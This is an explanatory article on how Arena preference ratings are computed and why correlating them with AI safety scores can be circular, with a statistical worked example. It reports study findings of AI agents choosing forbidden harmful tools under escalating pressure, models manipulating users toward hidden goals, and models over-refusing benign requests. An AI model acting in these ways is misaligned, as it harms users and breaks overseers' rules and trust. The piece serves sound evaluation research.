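# Circularity when model safety is correlated with human preference ratings

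## How preference ratings of models are made and used

A preference rating is a number that summarises how often people choose one AI model's answers over those of other models. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. (It was called LMArena until January 2026, and LMSYS Chatbot Arena before that.) Many researchers who ask whether more capable models are also safer use the Arena score as their measure of capability and correlate it with results on safety tests.

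Voters judge the whole answer, so they may react to its tone, length, caveats or the model's refusal to help. Some safety tests score those same traits. When a preference rating and a safety test both reflect the same trait, part of the correlation between capability and safety comes from the choice of measure and could appear even if the two were unrelated.

### What happens in a vote

A visitor to Arena types whatever they like, and two randomly drawn models answer side by side with their names hidden. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, says that the visitor then picks the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until one does better. The site shows the names only after the vote. This process has barely changed since. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated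 in November 2026, adds that the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast once the names are visible do not count.

Arena also discards some votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model identify itself (under 4% of votes) and keeps only a limited sample of very common prompts, which removes about another 10%. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from visitors who were chatting with a single chosen model when their session was turned into a battle between two random ones, as now sometimes happens. These visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the statistical model behind the scores.

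Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison partly because they saw no way to have so many different people apply one grading rubric. A vote does not include the voter's reason, so a loss for getting a fact wrong counts the same as a loss for declining the request.

### From votes to a score

To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a single strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

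P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning. Fitting selects the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

Until late 2023 the site used online Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for people, whose skill changes. LMSYS, the research collective that then ran the site, explained in a December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, that most AI models stay fixed and that it had the full history of votes, so the order of games need not matter. Switching to Bradley-Terry gave steadier ratings and better confidence intervals. The update counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, a convention that Tang, Zhang and colleagues have since questioned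 in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

Raw strengths are small numbers around zero, so the site stretches them to look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe this as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and call it "a purely cosmetic transformation". The 400 belongs to strengths in base-10 logarithms. For strengths in natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the multiplier is 400/ln(10), or about 174, the conversion that Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* derives. With ratings R(A) and R(B) on this scale, the formula becomes

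P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A lead of 400 points gives A odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of winning.

Near an even match, the curve rises by ln(10)/1600 for each rating point, which is about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. One percentage point of win rate therefore corresponds to about 7 rating points.

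That rule matters a good deal at the top of the leaderboard, where models have similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the leaderboard, gives these scores for text models in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The last column shows the results of the formula above.

| Rank | Model | Score | Expected wins for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
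| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |

The model in 22nd place should still win about 44 of every 100 battles against the leader. Any habit that lowers a model's win rate by two percentage points lowers its rating by about 14 points, which is the gap between first and third place.

Sampling error is of a similar size for new models and smaller for established ones. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points in win rate either way, or roughly 22 rating points. The margin shrinks as votes accumulate, and in a worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that released the site's rating code, it is about 6 points either way for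 Gemini 2.5 Pro. More votes reduce only random error, so they don't remove the effect of voters reacting consistently to some trait of the answers.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. The same worked example rates Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, at 1124, below GPT-4-Turbo's table-leading 1217 in December 2023, only because the two fits have different baselines. The rise in the top score from 1217 to 1527 in three years therefore needs careful interpretation. At face value, it means that today's leader would beat the 2023 leader about 86% of the time, but Arena has since changed its filters, weighting and mix of prompts. It has also adopted style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers that LMSYS (2024) introduced.

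### Who votes, and on what

Chiang and colleagues give the fullest and oldest public description of Arena's voters. They collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%. They expected their users to be mostly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models. Arena's *FAQ* now lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", without giving numbers for each group.

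The site began as a project at UC Berkeley and moved to its own address in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By September 2025 it had collected over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models (Zhang, *LMArena*, 2025). When it took its present name, Arena, in January 2026, it reported 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Comparing the number of conversations with the number of votes suggests that only a small share of conversations end in a counted vote, so voters have selected themselves twice, first by using the site and then by voting.

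Arena users' prompts are varied and mostly ordinary. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. An automatic filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. When Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified as expert-level.

This mix of prompts affects the rating, which averages over all of them. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama-2-70b-chat, a much weaker open model. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. A difference in ability that is obvious on hard prompts can almost disappear on easy ones, where something other than ability has to decide the vote.

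To test the quality of the votes in the same paper, Berkeley graduate students judged a sample of battles again without seeing the models' names, using a search engine to check facts. The crowd agreed with individual members of this expert group in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The agreement is respectable for anonymous volunteers, but the gap also means that the crowd somewhat underrates accuracy. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 87% to 89% of battles, compared with 81% for the crowd.

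### Why researchers use the rating as a measure of capability

A capability proxy is any measurable number that stands in for a model's general ability. The Arena score is an attractive proxy because it is free and available for most models that anyone would want to study, both open and proprietary. Arena publishes the full history of its leaderboards for download, with and without style control, and a researcher with safety results for thirty models can usually find ratings for nearly all of them.

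Arena's scores also have no ceiling. A fixed exam stops separating models once they all score close to 100%, and its questions can leak into training data. Arena's users keep submitting new prompts, and a better model can always win more battles and raise its score. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, acknowledges that live prompts let the test evolve along with the models. It objects that companies privately tested many variants and published only the best result, and that large companies received far more of the voting data, which helped them tune their models to the site.

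Arena scores are also familiar, so a reader who sees "Arena score" on the horizontal axis of a chart needs no explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

It is less clear whether the score measures capability, and its makers had a somewhat different aim. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their 2024 conference slides for *Chatbot Arena*. Satisfaction and capability usually rise together, but LMSYS found a puzzling case early on. In its December 2023 update, the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version that replaced it scored 1152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. To check whether its users had changed in the meantime, the team brought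 the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes. The old version did as well as before. Voters apparently did prefer it, but the votes alone don't show whether it was more capable or just more pleasant to use.

A similar oddity appears in the November 2026 table, where Claude Fable 5.2, new that week, scored 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same company and had been listed on Arena since February. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, a September 2025 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, found that ratings had risen roughly in a straight line over time, and added that "we have no idea what the metric is actually optimizing for".

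### The other half of the correlation

A safety score is a model's result on a test of harmful, dishonest or risky behaviour. Some of these tests count failures and others count successes, so comparing them requires reversing some scores to make a higher number always mean a safer model.

Many of these tests look at refusals, which are answers that decline the request. In an ethical refusal, the model cites harm or policy, as when it will not explain how to build a bomb. In a technical refusal, it cites a lack of ability or information, as when it has no access to today's share prices. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Hedging means answering the question but adding disclaimers, caveats or statements of uncertainty.

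The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the relation between two sets of numbers fits a straight line. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a linear fit to the other accounts for, so an r of 0.7 corresponds to about half. Spearman's coefficient, a common variant, applies the same calculation to ranks. Multiplying all the ratings by 400 or adding 1000 to them changes neither coefficient.

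Neither coefficient shows why two numbers move together. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their study measured models' helpfulness but "overlooks their safety aspects", and they saw a need for a parallel way to evaluate safety. Yet voters see refusals and caveats, and these affect their votes. A correlation between a safety score and the Arena score may therefore come partly from traits that both the voters and the safety test are scoring, rather than entirely from a link between safety and ability.

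## Studies that compare safety with preference ratings

Safety researchers don't agree on what the Arena score measures. Some use it as a measure of capability, others as a record of what people like, and a 2024 study counted it among the safety benchmarks. Each of their comparisons covers only 10 to 26 models, so a single correlation coefficient may be weak evidence.

### Harmful choices under pressure

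*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what AI agents (language models that can call software tools) do when the safe way to finish a task keeps failing and a forbidden way would work. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a role in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation" (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources, for example) and two tools that are both supposed to complete the task. The instructions name the harmful tool, describe the damage it would do and forbid its use. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the underlying system, so it has nothing to debug.

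The agent then receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. The senders rise in authority, from automated notifications to board members. Within a run, all the messages use the same theme, such as a deadline, money or the agent's own replacement. There are six themes, which brings the total to 5,874 test cases. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each level of pressure, and if it abandons the task, it receives the next message. A run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or the messages run out. A model's PropensityScore is the percentage of runs in which it called the harmful tool, averaged over the four fields.

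| Developer | Runs with a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 10.5%, o4-mini 15.8%, o3-mini 33.2%, GPT-4o 46.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 12.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 32B 22.9%, Qwen 3 8B 75.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 55.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 66.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 77.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0% |

Under pressure, the average was 46.9%, up from 18.6% before. More than 99% of the time, the models answered that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the increase. But many of them relied on the tool's name to decide whether to use it. When the researchers gave the tool an innocuous name and left the warnings in place, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

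Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with the Arena scores of 15 October 2025. They defined safety as 100 minus the PropensityScore and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena score. They concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety under pressure. Their main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the highest Arena scores and made the most harmful choices. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a high Arena score but made very few harmful choices.

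The sign is slightly ambiguous because the chart's caption presents the 0.10 as a correlation with the PropensityScore itself, which would make the correlation with safety −0.10. The coefficient is so small that the sign hardly matters.

### What twelve models can show

A correlation from a small sample is a rough estimate, and Fisher's method gives an idea of how rough. It converts the correlation r into

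z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which varies from sample to sample in an approximately normal way, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.10, z is also about 0.10. If the chart includes all 12 models in the table, the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33, and the 95% interval for z runs from −0.55 to 0.75. Converted back into correlations, that is −0.50 to +0.64.

The data are compatible with capable models being much less safe, much safer, or no different in safety, so they don't support a conclusion as strong as "largely decoupled". With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so a study of this size would miss many relationships that matter. The same estimate of 0.10 from about 40 models would at least rule out correlations above 0.4.

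Even this interval is probably too narrow. Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent draws, but these 12 come from five companies. OpenAI's four models made harmful choices in 26% of runs on average and Google's three in 75%. Models from one company tend to share training data and safety methods, so a second Gemini model adds less information than a model from a new developer. One company's approach to safety, combined with its leaderboard position, can therefore shift the overall coefficient.

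The study does show that a model can have a high Arena score and still behave unsafely in this test, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

### Manipulation at the top of the leaderboard

A more recent comparison points towards a negative relation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversations each, about purchases, life plans, emotional troubles, civic issues and unclear rules. GPT-4o played a user whose profile included psychological weak points. The model under test played the assistant, with a prompt that described those weak points and gave it a hidden goal. It wrote private thoughts before each of its four replies. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, reading both the thoughts and the replies and rating 15 manipulation strategies, such as false urgency and flattery, from 0 to 10. The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 150.

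Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2) averaged above 30, and each differed significantly from each of the other nine. Yue and colleagues then looked up the Arena scores of 12 of the models on 12 May 2026 (they had none for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro). Five scored above 1420. They were GPT-5.4, at 1468, and the four manipulative models, which ranged from 1424 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1492 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suggest that greater capability may raise the risk of manipulation, but that GPT-5.4 shows a capable model need not be manipulative, perhaps because of its safety training.

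They give no correlation coefficient, but manipulation and the Arena score are probably related. If they were unrelated, the chance that all four high-risk models would land among the top five of twelve would be 5 in 495, or about 1%. The four models also come from four different companies, so this pattern is less likely than the one in *PropensityBench* to reflect one developer's habits.

The cause is harder to identify. The seven models with lower Arena scores are mostly older or smaller, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Claude Haiku, so anything that changed between them and the latest flagships could be responsible. Capability is a plausible cause, because pursuing a hidden goal over several turns takes skill, and a model that follows instructions better will pursue it more effectively.

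But the scoring also picks up traits that voters may like. The judge is told to count even one extra empathetic sentence as possible manipulation and not to give zeros lightly. Length may matter too, since the five top-rated models wrote replies about twice as long, on average, as the other seven. Longer replies give the judge more material to find strategies in, and they tend to do well in votes. Length can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies and stayed out of the high-risk group. The manipulation scores are also noisy. After standardisation, the judge's totals correlated at only 0.46 with those of human annotators.

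### Studies that treat the rating as preference

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on social stereotypes, on replies to users who want approval for harmful habits, and on hallucination, which means presenting false content as true. It reports a "disconnect" between resistance to hallucination and human preference, because the models that people like best are not necessarily the most resistant. *Phare* treats this as evidence that popularity is a poor guide to truthfulness, whereas *PropensityBench* treated a weak relation with the Arena score as evidence about capability. The interpretation in *Phare* is closer to what voters do on the site.

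The same study also found that 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation when the instructions asked for brief answers, with drops of up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain why a question's premise is false. If voters favour longer answers, length alone should give popular models an advantage on this test, so other differences between the models must offset that advantage to produce the disconnect.

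Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, collected their own blind votes at a conference and online instead of using the public leaderboard. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then tested the resulting models on 16 capability benchmarks and four safety benchmarks. Because the models share a base, differences between them come from the later training. The researchers note that with ten models, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could be chance.

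The safety results show no simple pattern. On StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the three worst models came second, seventh and eighth in the style-controlled human ratings. On FORTRESS, which mixes dangerous requests with benign ones, the model with the lowest risk score was ranked ninth of ten by voters. It refused 22.8% of the benign prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model. Its refusals improved its risk score and may have lost it votes, but nearly a quarter of its answers were under 150 characters, and voters may have disliked that just as much.

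In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's chat model, but its StrongREJECT score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points, and its score for harmful help fell from 12.2 to 1.2. These two cases support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that gains in preference "do not by themselves establish safer behavior".

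Separate capability measurements also made it possible to check whether the ratings tracked capability. The rank correlation between style-controlled ratings and progress on capability benchmarks was 0.72 in the first stage and 0.30 in the second. With ten models, the drop could be due to chance, but it gives little confidence that a small set of ratings can stand in for capability.

### The Arena score as a measure of alignment

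In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They treated Arena as one of the safety benchmarks, rather than as a rating to compare them with, and classed it as a measure of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its operators want. For 26 chat models, they combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score and computed its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. The correlation for Arena was 62.1%, or 0.62 on the scale used above. Arena's correlation with the amount of computation used in training was almost the same, at 61.5%.

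"Safetywashing" treats a correlation with capabilities below 40% as low. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Arena behaved almost like one of them. The paper's explanation is that "humans prefer smarter models", so aligning a model with people's preferences partly means making it smarter. A company could then train a larger model and present its higher Arena score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

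Researchers still use preference ratings to assess alignment benchmarks. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) orders 23 models by their Arena rankings and measures how closely each benchmark reproduces that order.

The two uses are hard to reconcile. If the Arena score measures alignment, as Ren and colleagues claimed, then the 0.10 in *PropensityBench* means that two safety measures barely agree. If it measures capability, then the 0.62 in *Safetywashing* means that two capability measures agree moderately well. The correlations are compatible with both interpretations of the score.

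The 0.62 also gives a sense of how loosely the rating is tied to capability. Its square is 0.39, so the capabilities score accounts for roughly 39% of the variation in Arena ranks. The remainder is a mixture of noise, abilities that the 12 tests miss, and everything else that voters respond to. That leaves a lot of slack when the Arena score stands in for capability. Suppose it correlates at a with capability and at b with safety. The correlation between capability and safety can then lie anywhere in the range

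ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.62 and b = 0.10, the range is −0.72 to +0.84. These figures are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different sets of models and different kinds of coefficient. But the range does not come from sampling error, so even with thousands of models, a correlation of 0.10 with so loose a proxy would provide very little information about capability itself.

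### Which ratings the studies used

Few of these researchers discuss what the rating measures. Sehwag and colleagues call it "a widely used measure of general language capability" and, when presenting their correlation, do not mention that voters may also reward other things. Yue and colleagues explain that the scores come from votes for the preferred answer, then describe them as a common proxy for general performance. Le Jeune and colleagues do call the rating a measure of preference. Ren and colleagues discuss what it measures, but their concern is that capability affects a supposed alignment measure, not that refusals and tone affect a supposed capability measure. Only Huang and colleagues measure how presentation affects the votes. In their data, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

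They are also the only ones to report safety results beside ratings both with and without style control. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* uses style-controlled rankings and labels them as such. *PropensityBench* and *CogManip* do not specify a version, but according to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, so anyone who copied scores from the site in October 2025 or May 2026 probably got adjusted ones. *Safetywashing* appeared in the year LMSYS introduced the adjustment and probably used unadjusted scores. *Phare* appeared in the month the default changed and could have used either. The 0.10 and the 0.62 are therefore probably based on different versions of the Arena score, neither of which has a term for refusals.

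## What makes the correlation circular

A correlation between capability and safety is circular to the extent that it arises because the capability measure already includes a trait the safety score measures. Karl Pearson described the underlying statistical problem in 1897. If x, y and z are three unrelated quantities, the ratios x/z and y/z tend to rise and fall together because they share a denominator. Someone who saw only the ratios might conclude that x and y were linked.

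Psychologists who study work call a related problem criterion contamination. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the test score more than the employee's ability, so it is poor evidence that the test predicts good decisions. Arena differs in that its voters don't see safety scores. Its votes overlap with the safety tests because a trait, such as readiness to refuse, affects each separately.

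### A model with one shared trait

Suppose that each AI model has a capability C and a shared trait T, say its readiness to refuse. Its preference rating A and its safety score S are then

A = C + aT + noise

S = gC + dT + noise

The number a measures how voters react to the trait, and is negative if they penalise it and zero if they ignore it. The number d is the credit the safety test gives for the trait, and g is how much safety changes with capability when the trait stays the same. The noise in each line is random and independent of everything else. A researcher wants to know how S relates to C, but can see only A, not C.

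Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, and it can be multiplied out term by term. The noise drops out, which leaves

Cov(C, S) = g Var(C) + d Cov(C, T)

Cov(A, S) = g Var(C) + d Cov(C, T) + a × (g Cov(C, T) + d Var(T))

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of T with S, so the error from using the rating in place of capability is

Cov(A, S) − Cov(C, S) = a Cov(T, S)

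This is the circular term. It is zero if voters ignore the trait or if the trait has no relation to the safety score. When C and T are unrelated, it reduces to a × d × Var(T). A variance can't be negative, so the bias has the same sign as a × d.

If voters penalise refusals, the resulting bias can go in either direction, depending on the safety test. When the test credits refusals, the product of their effects on votes and on the test score is negative, and capable models look less safe than they are. A test of over-refusal marks refusals down, so the product is positive and capable models look safer than they are. Flattery would give a negative bias if voters enjoy it and the test counts it as a fault.

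### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. C, T and S each have a variance of 1, C and T are unrelated, g is 0.4 and d is 0.6. Capability then accounts for 0.16 of the variance in safety, the trait for 0.36, and noise for the remaining 0.48. The rating has no noise of its own. The true correlation between capability and safety is 0.40.

Now let a be −0.5, so that a one-standard-deviation increase in the tendency to refuse lowers a model's rating as much as a half-standard-deviation drop in capability. The rating's covariance with safety falls from 0.40 to 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Its standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, because the rating now varies with the tendency to refuse as well as with capability. Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives a correlation of 0.09.

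| Measure compared with safety | Covariance | SD of measure | SD of safety score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability itself | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rating, voters penalise the trait (a = −0.5) | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Rating, voters reward the trait (a = +0.5) | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Rating with random noise in place of the trait | 0.40 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
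| Rating with the trait removed | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Trait removed from rating and safety score | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The row with random noise shows how much of the drop from 0.40 to 0.09 comes from attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by imprecise measurement. Noise with the same variance as the voters' reaction lowers the correlation only to 0.36, so attenuation accounts for 0.04 of the drop and circularity for the other 0.27. Unlike attenuation, circularity can also reverse a correlation's sign. In this example, the correlation turns negative once a falls below −0.67.

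Circularity can produce a correlation even when capability has no bearing on safety. If g is zero, the example with a = −0.5 still gives a correlation of −0.27. A correlation of that size would be hard to detect among the 12 models Sehwag and colleagues tested in *PropensityBench*, but with 54 models it would pass the usual 5% significance test. Adding models or votes therefore makes the wrong answer look more certain.

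The last two rows of the table differ in where the trait is removed. Removing it from the rating alone leaves capability, so the correlation returns to 0.40. Removing it from the safety score as well leaves only the part of safety unrelated to refusing, and capability explains a larger share of that smaller remainder. The resulting 0.50 is the correlation among models that are equally ready to refuse. It is valid, but it isn't a corrected version of 0.40. The distinction is easy to miss because partial correlation, the standard way to "control for" a variable, removes it from both the rating and the safety score. Removing the right amount from the rating also requires a good estimate of a, which is harder to get from real votes than in an example where a is given.

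### Other reasons capability and safety move together

If capability were measured perfectly, a would be zero, so the circularity would disappear. Several other problems with these correlations would remain.

Capability and safety can be correlated because they share a common cause. Newer models tend to be more capable and have usually benefited from more safety research, so release date alone can make both rise together. The developer can also be a common cause. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of how models respond to benign and harmful prompts, found that refusal behaviour is stable within model families across generations and sizes. It attributes this to post-training, when developers shape a model's conduct after it has learned from text.

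Suppose, in the example above, that the developers with the strongest models also train them to be cautious, so C and T correlate at 0.5. The true correlation between capability and safety is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and 0.30 of that comes from this tendency among developers. With a = −0.5, the correlation measured with the rating would be only 0.35. A researcher who removed the circularity would recover the 0.70, which correctly describes these models but doesn't show that making a model more capable makes it safer.

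A safety test can also partly measure capability. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probabilities a model states and the actual outcomes. Researchers use it to measure calibration, such as whether a model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it correlated at 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. In the equations, this overlap makes g larger. A better measure of capability would only strengthen the correlation, so the remedy is to use a different safety test.

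A trait can also result from capability. Ren and colleagues tested how often models repeat back the answer a user prefers, and more capable chat models resisted this less (a correlation of −66.8%). The correlation was almost the same for base models, which have not yet had chat training (−65.6%). This suggests the tendency comes more from scale than from any developer's chat training. If so, the trait is part of how capability affects safety, and removing it from the safety score would remove a real effect. If voters like a model that agrees with them, using the rating could still add a circular term that makes an already negative covariance more negative.

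### One model, with and without a filter

A company could offer the same trained model in two versions, one with a filter that refuses any request that looks dangerous. The two versions have the same ability, but the filtered one loses some votes when it refuses and scores somewhat higher on a test of harmful requests. On a chart of safety against rating, the line between the two points slopes downward, and a difference in ability can't be the reason.

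Even rare refusals could noticeably lower a model's rating. If the filter acted in 5% of battles and the model lost all of them, when it would have won half without the filter, its win rate would fall by 2.5 percentage points. Near an even match, that is about 17 rating points.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold the same model with and without certain safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. Arena's score for Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore a rating of the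 model together with its classifiers.

The real filter is milder than the hypothetical one. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The effect on votes should therefore be well below 17 points.

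The filter's effect on safety scores depends on the test. When Anthropic sent both versions single harmful requests, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable scored 84.3% to Mythos's 88.0%, because 20.9% of its attempts hit a safety refusal and went to Opus 4.8. So the filter lowered a capability score without measurably changing the safety score for single requests. In a test where an automated attacker tried to get help with short hacking tasks, it succeeded on 5% of them with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which had its own default safeguards. The filter would considerably improve a safety score based on that test.

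A filter can even lower a safety score. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the September versions, quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks "measures slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallbacks are older models, and they answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. For the same filter, d can be positive, near zero or slightly negative, so knowing that a model has more safeguards is not enough to infer the direction of the bias.

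### A weak model that hedges and a strong model that rarely refuses

Suppose a model is one standard deviation below average in capability and adds caveats to every answer, which puts it two standard deviations above average on hedging. With the numbers from the worked example, hedging as the shared trait, and no noise, the model would have a rating of −1 and a safety score of −0.4 if it hedged an average amount. Its caveats lower the rating to −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2 and raise the safety score to −0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = +0.8, so it looks much weaker than it is and much safer than its peers. A few models like this in a sample would sharply lower the correlation.

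Whether all of this counts as circularity depends on why the model hedges. Expressing uncertainty more often is reasonable for a model with less knowledge. If weakness causes the hedging, then weaker models would score higher on this part of the safety test even if capability were measured perfectly. Only the extra rating point that the model loses for its caveats is circular.

A strong model that refuses only when it should raises a different difficulty, because "readiness to refuse" then covers two traits. Refusing harmful requests raises a model's safety score, while refusing harmless ones annoys voters. Claude Mythos 5 comes close to this ideal on Anthropic's own tests, where it refused 0.03% of benign requests. A model like this gets both a high rating and a high safety score, but this agreement isn't circular, because the rating doesn't depend on the model's refusals of harmful requests.

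The two traits need not be correlated across models. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones had a correlation of only −0.032. If voters react only to unjustified refusals and the safety test scores only justified ones, the circular term becomes a × d times the covariance of the two traits. In the worked example, this term shrinks from −0.30 to about −0.01, and the correlation with the rating becomes 0.35, almost the same as with random noise.

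This seriously limits the argument, at least for refusals. Voters may also mark down justified refusals, but they rarely see any because few requests on Arena are unsafe. A safety test is more exposed to circularity if it uses borderline prompts or counts a refusal as safe regardless of what the user asked.

### What has to be true for a study to be circular

The argument that a particular study's correlation is circular depends on the same trait affecting how people vote, counting toward the safety score, and varying between the models.

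In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) came close to isolating a preference judge's reaction. They compared four open models with versions of the same models that lacked the main effect of safety training. They made these versions by editing the weights to remove a single internal direction linked to refusing, which leaves most abilities intact. Both versions answered harmless requests that look dangerous, in six languages. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, and the altered version's share of wins measured how much safety training had reduced helpfulness.

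On the hardest set of prompts, outright refusals were the main source of this penalty. On two easier sets, they explained little of it, and the judge still often preferred the altered version. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how usable and complete the information was. So the trait that loses votes may be broader than refusing, and a count of refusals would miss part of it. The penalty was also larger in most of the other languages than in English, which suggests that it can depend on who is voting. However, an AI judge isn't a human voter, and the researchers chose their prompts to provoke caution, so the results are weak evidence of how large the penalty is among Arena's mostly ordinary requests.

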